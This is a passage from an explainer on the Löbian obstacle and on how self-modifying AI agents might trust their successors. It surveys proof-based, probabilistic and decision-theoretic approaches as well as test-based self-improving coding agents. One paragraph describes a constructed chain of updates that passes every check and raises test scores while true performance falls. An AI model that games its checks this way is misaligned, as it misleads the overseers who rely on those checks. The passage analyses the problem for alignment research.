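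This leaves the derivation intact but weakens the reason for wanting proofs. A partial answer in Fallenstein's interview is that an AI could prove how its code would run on an ideal computer, then use probability and error correction to deal with real hardware. That may handle faulty registers, but it helps less when the goal concerns the world outside the computer.

Hibbard's conference paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* also makes a second objection. It proposes that agents reason with a theory of finitely many objects, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. An agent could in principle settle any statement in such a theory by checking a finite number of cases, and the theory cannot express its own consistency in the form that Gödel's theorem requires. But Hibbard estimated the universe's capacity at 10¹²⁴ bits, and he accepted that a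 real agent might lack the resources to check the cases and have to search for proofs instead. A1 would then still have no practical way to establish that A0's proofs are reliable.

Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he replied to reviewers who expected AI to use heuristics that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method will probably not work well either.

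### Systems that test their successors

Engineers have since built self-improving systems that do without proofs. These are often named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. Their system starts with one coding agent that runs on a fixed language model and can edit its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify itself, and tests the new version on coding tasks. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even those with lower scores, since they may lead to better agents later. After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems,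 and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in these systems, because no agent has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor has proved it. But the systems also lack the assurance that the proofs were meant to provide. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the obstacle as a formal limit on certifying successors, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

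*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always returns a verdict on an update can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, one can construct an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. This limit is different from the Löbian obstacle. A check that demands proofs can avoid every false approval if its axioms are true, but it then rejects some good updates, including successors of the kind that A1 could not approve.

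Moser and colleagues also considered checks that run each update for a limited time and choose from a limited number of proposals. Such a check can reliably pick out updates that raise the test score. But they constructed a chain of updates that all pass the check, in which the test score rises at every step and true performance falls.

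## Ways round the obstacle and what each one costs

The easiest response to the obstacle is to tell the agent that its proof system is sound. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the agent hold this belief about its logic L outside L itself, so it can accept an L-proof from any source. One reply points out that L and the new belief form a larger system that can prove L sound but not itself, so the agent is no better off than one using T+1.

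That exchange suggests four questions to ask of any proposed solution:

- Does the successor keep the parent's full proof system?
- Can the chain of successors go on without limit?
- Can the parent approve a successor without predicting its exact actions?
- Does the parent have grounds for its trust, or does the design simply assume it?

### The waterfall

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives two constructions that allow an endless chain of agents. One is Herreshoff's "waterfall", an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … Each theory contains PA and trusts the next, so every agent's theory is at least as strong as PA.

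The construction uses a condition that is easy to check case by case but hard to prove in general. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory. PA can settle ψ(n) for any particular n by calculation. But if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove its own consistency. The axioms of Tₙ are those of PA plus, for every X:

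If Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then (if ψ(n), then X).

Suppose an agent using T₅ wants to leave the registers to a successor using T₆. It knows from the successor's code that the successor writes two numbers only if T₆ proves them correct. The axiom then implies that any numbers the successor writes are correct, provided that 5 does not code a contradiction in ZF. The agent checks that 5 does not, and approves the successor without knowing what it will write. The successor can approve an agent using T₇ in the same way.

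These theories are not obviously consistent, since each one refers to the next in an endless chain. The proof starts by supposing that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Let N be the smallest such number. Then ψ(N) is false, so the extra axioms of T_N are trivially true and T_N is sound. That makes the axioms of the theory before it true as well, and so on back to T₀. This argument can be formalized in ZF, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that too, by exhibiting the contradiction. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

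However, Löb's theorem implies that the theories are not sound. Let F be "ZF is inconsistent", and let X be "every Tₙ proves F". Suppose PA proves X. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves F, and its axiom then gives "if ψ(n), then F". F also holds if ψ(n) is false, so every Tₙ proves F, which is X. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Every theory in the waterfall therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent.

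Some of what the theories prove is still reliable. If a consistent theory that contains PA proves that *every* number passes some mechanical check, it is right, because PA can prove that any counterexample fails the check, and that would make the theory inconsistent. But such a theory can be wrong when it proves that *some* number fails the check, as these theories are wrong about ZF. So an agent in the waterfall may be trustworthy when its goal is that nothing ever goes wrong, but not when its goal is that something eventually happens.

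MIRI's researchers called the resulting failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some time. Each agent can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself, and nobody ever does. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, lists this as a direct result of the waterfall's self-trust, though a modified version called the consistency waterfall avoids it. Fallenstein and Soares discussed the paradox alongside the Löbian obstacle in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report that MIRI released in January 2015. An agent must trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them. One contributor to *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* suggested that agents who value later rewards less might escape the paradox, since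 waiting would then make the reward worth less to them.

The waterfall also fails the first question, since the theory changes at every step. An agent that demands proof of its own future safety can't trust itself to continue unchanged, even when it has nothing to improve. The workshop notes call this the "AI suicide problem", because the agent would replace itself every time it examined its code.

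### Parametric polymorphism

In Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, parent and successor share one theory. Its language has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. Its axioms are those of PA plus, for every formula X(κ):

If κ > 0 and this theory proves X(κ), then X(κ−1).

The new axioms state that whatever the theory proves is true once κ is lowered by one. This is sound whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the axioms are vacuously true, so everything the theory proves is true when κ is 0. That is what the axioms state when κ is 1, so they are true then too. The same argument works for 2 and so on.

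Suppose an agent acts only after proving that its action will lead to no accident for κ steps. Its successor will take over tomorrow with the same theory and the same rule, so it will act only if the theory proves that κ steps from tomorrow are safe. By the axiom, today's agent can infer that κ−1 steps from tomorrow are safe. It checks today's step itself, which makes κ steps from today, so it can approve the successor. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) Each successor can approve the next in the same way, indefinitely, and no agent has to predict another's actions.

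The trust is also justified, but part of the justification lies outside the agent. The agent proves only that κ steps are safe. We can conclude that every step is safe because we know the theory is sound for every value of κ.

The method also works only for goals that fit this countdown. The workshop notes describe an agent facing a hard decision that sees an exact copy of itself solve the same problem. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proof and would save time by taking the same action. But the copy's proof covers κ steps, and the agent can infer only κ−1 from it, one fewer than it needs. An agent that reads one of its own old theorems in a notebook has a similar difficulty. A commenter thought agents should refuse to imitate, because otherwise anyone could make an agent take any action by predicting that it would. The notes now specify that the copy did the work itself.

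Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as evidence that the obstacle is avoidable, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles about rational agents. Their reservations make sense, since the number 5 has nothing to do with whether a successor reasons well, and a sensible agent should not trust a theorem less because it proved the theorem last week. According to the workshop notes, Yudkowsky also objected that an agent using the κ method trusts its future self only because that self is in the future.

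Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) showed how to implement a later form, model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL4. It requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so big that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

### Changing what the agent has to prove

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver replaced truth with a weaker standard, calling a sentence "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible", but not the step back. The resulting system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, a form of soundness that Löb's theorem does not forbid.

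Weaver first applied this to an assistant that only looks for proofs. He proposed that if A licenses an action, then "A is assertible" should license it too. An agent can then act once it learns that its assistant has proved A, without checking the proof. The proposal doesn't cover a successor that acts for itself, because the parent must approve all of the successor's future judgements at once.

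For that case Weaver used degrees of assertibility. A sentence is "assertible to degree 2" if it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for higher degrees. All the agents use the same proof system. The first agent acts only if it can prove that its goal is assertible to degree κ₁, the second uses κ₂, and each κ is one more than the next. When the second agent acts, the system has proved that the goal is assertible to degree κ₂. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so the goal is assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which equals κ₁. This meets the first agent's standard, so the first agent can approve the second. The chain of agents has no end.

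No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can go down forever, so the κs must be nonstandard. Weaver suspected that any solution would be of this kind unless someone changed the problem. His system must also drop the law that every sentence is either true or false, at least for sentences about assertibility, because otherwise it would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

The larger drawback is that an agent can never conclude that a sentence is true because it is assertible. Weaver notes that all the axioms still hold if every sentence counts as assertible, so the agent cannot rule out that its standard excludes nothing. Weaver did prove, from outside the system, that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, his basic system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, to any finite degree. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a similar approach, in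 which a program proves that safety proofs will exist instead of proving safety directly. He expects the method to be brittle.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the logic of belief instead. Standard logics of belief include positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X. This is the counterpart of the third derivability condition. Ahrenbach shows that if these logics also allow self-referential sentences, they yield Löb's theorem, which leads to a contradiction because the logics require the agent's beliefs to be consistent. Dropping positive introspection blocks the derivation. In its place, Ahrenbach requires only that an agent that believes X considers it possible that it knows X.

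This works for belief, but the logic has no axiom that beliefs are true, so a parent still can't rely on what its successor believes. The logic does have such an axiom for knowledge, but there the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach wants to allow lead to a contradiction. Let L be "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and it would not know L. So the agent does not know L, which proves L. But another of Ahrenbach's rules is that the agent knows every theorem, so it does know L. Richard Montague published a similar contradiction in 1963. The proof doesn't use positive introspection.

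A program that acts on proofs cannot choose to drop the third condition anyway, because PA can prove it.

### Probability in place of proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows roughly what its own probabilities are. It is certain that it assigns heads a probability below 90%. So it is certain of the sentence "if I assign heads a probability of at least 90%, then the coin will land heads", because the "if" part is false. This is a reflection principle for heads, and the agent accepts it without being certain of heads. PA can't do the same, because it can never prove that a sentence is unprovable.

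The proof of Löb's theorem also fails, because it relies on the second derivability condition, which lets an agent combine A → B with A to get B. An agent that assigns a probability of at least 90% to each of A → B and A may assign only 80% to B.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that an agent can have this kind of self-knowledge about all its probabilities. Let P(X) be the probability the agent gives X. Their reflection principle is:

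If a < P(X) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to "a < P(X) < b".

The agent knows each of its probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly, and this small uncertainty prevents paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than ½". If the agent were certain that P(G) was less than ½, it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. The principle instead allows P(G) to be exactly ½. The agent knows that P(G) is extremely close to ½ but not whether it is below, so it gives G a probability of ½.

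No computer can calculate these probabilities in full. A parent also needs to know that its successor's beliefs are right, and a system's knowledge of its own beliefs gives no reason to think they are. The workshop notes add that the system has its own version of the procrastination paradox, and leave open whether it overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, made progress on both problems. A logical inductor is a program that gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. The probabilities are like market prices for bets that pay $1 if a sentence turns out to be true. The program sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust, which is the probabilistic version of the step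 that A1 could not take. If a logical inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence X will be above 70%, it already gives X about 70% or more on that supposition, and the approximation improves as the program runs.

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later actions. The LessWrong wiki entry on Löb's theorem treats the obstacle as much less important after this result, which is fair to the theorem but too optimistic about tiling. Sam Eisenstat did prove a tiling result for logical inductors, for an agent that chooses 0 or 1 at every step forever and whose goal gives very little weight to the distant future. The agent comes to expect its later choices to do at least as well as other sequences it could easily compute. But the proof proceeds one step at a time and stops working beyond a limit fixed in advance, and changing its assumptions exposes further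 obstacles.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) followed up Armstrong's observation by studying agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self.

One approach uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Under most decision theories, an agent still refuses once the coin has landed heads, so an agent that foresaw the game would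 want to rewrite itself first. A UDT agent pays, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, specifying what to do in every situation. The tiling theorem assumes "policy fairness", meaning that the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour. The proof is that for any policy that includes rewriting the agent's code, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two are equally good under policy fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

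Demski and colleagues did not find this satisfying. An agent that chooses all its future actions in one calculation has no later decisions to trust, so the result doesn't follow the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Green is best, but an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion will press red on this one too. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good. The paper calls this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts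 to the agent believing its own decisions are good, which is the trust the paper set out to explain.

Their third theorem comes closer. The agent knows that its later self will take the action with the highest expected utility, but not which action that will be. The main new assumption is "faith in joint argmax" (the argmax is the option with the highest value). Roughly, the agent must expect "whatever turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best option it could name. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows each rewrite to change the agent's response to only one situation, and no rewrite can set off another, so it does not cover replacing the agent with a new design.

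*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later manuscript, weakens the faith assumption. The agent's preference for self-modification can be no larger than the error in its estimate of its later choice. If the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards, then under further conditions its average error shrinks to zero, and so does its average preference for modifying itself.

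One of those conditions is that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in another. The manuscript offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can settle for the best policy within a restricted class, which may exclude the best one overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The second option also requires rewards whose average never changes, and a one-off decision gives the agent no chance to explore. Even if the agent can explore and its long-run average error is zero, it could still make a disastrous error at any particular step. MIRI originally wanted proofs that would rule out such errors.

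UDT is also difficult to base on a logical inductor, because it relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and it produced no tiling theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* also assumes that the agent and its modified self share the same probabilities. It leaves open what happens when a successor runs its own inductor, as a separately built agent like A0 presumably would, but suggests that the parent might send the successor information about how to reason. This idea draws on Demski's work on communication between UDT agents. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski traces that work to a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Garrabrant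 became excited about using communication to improve the theorems.
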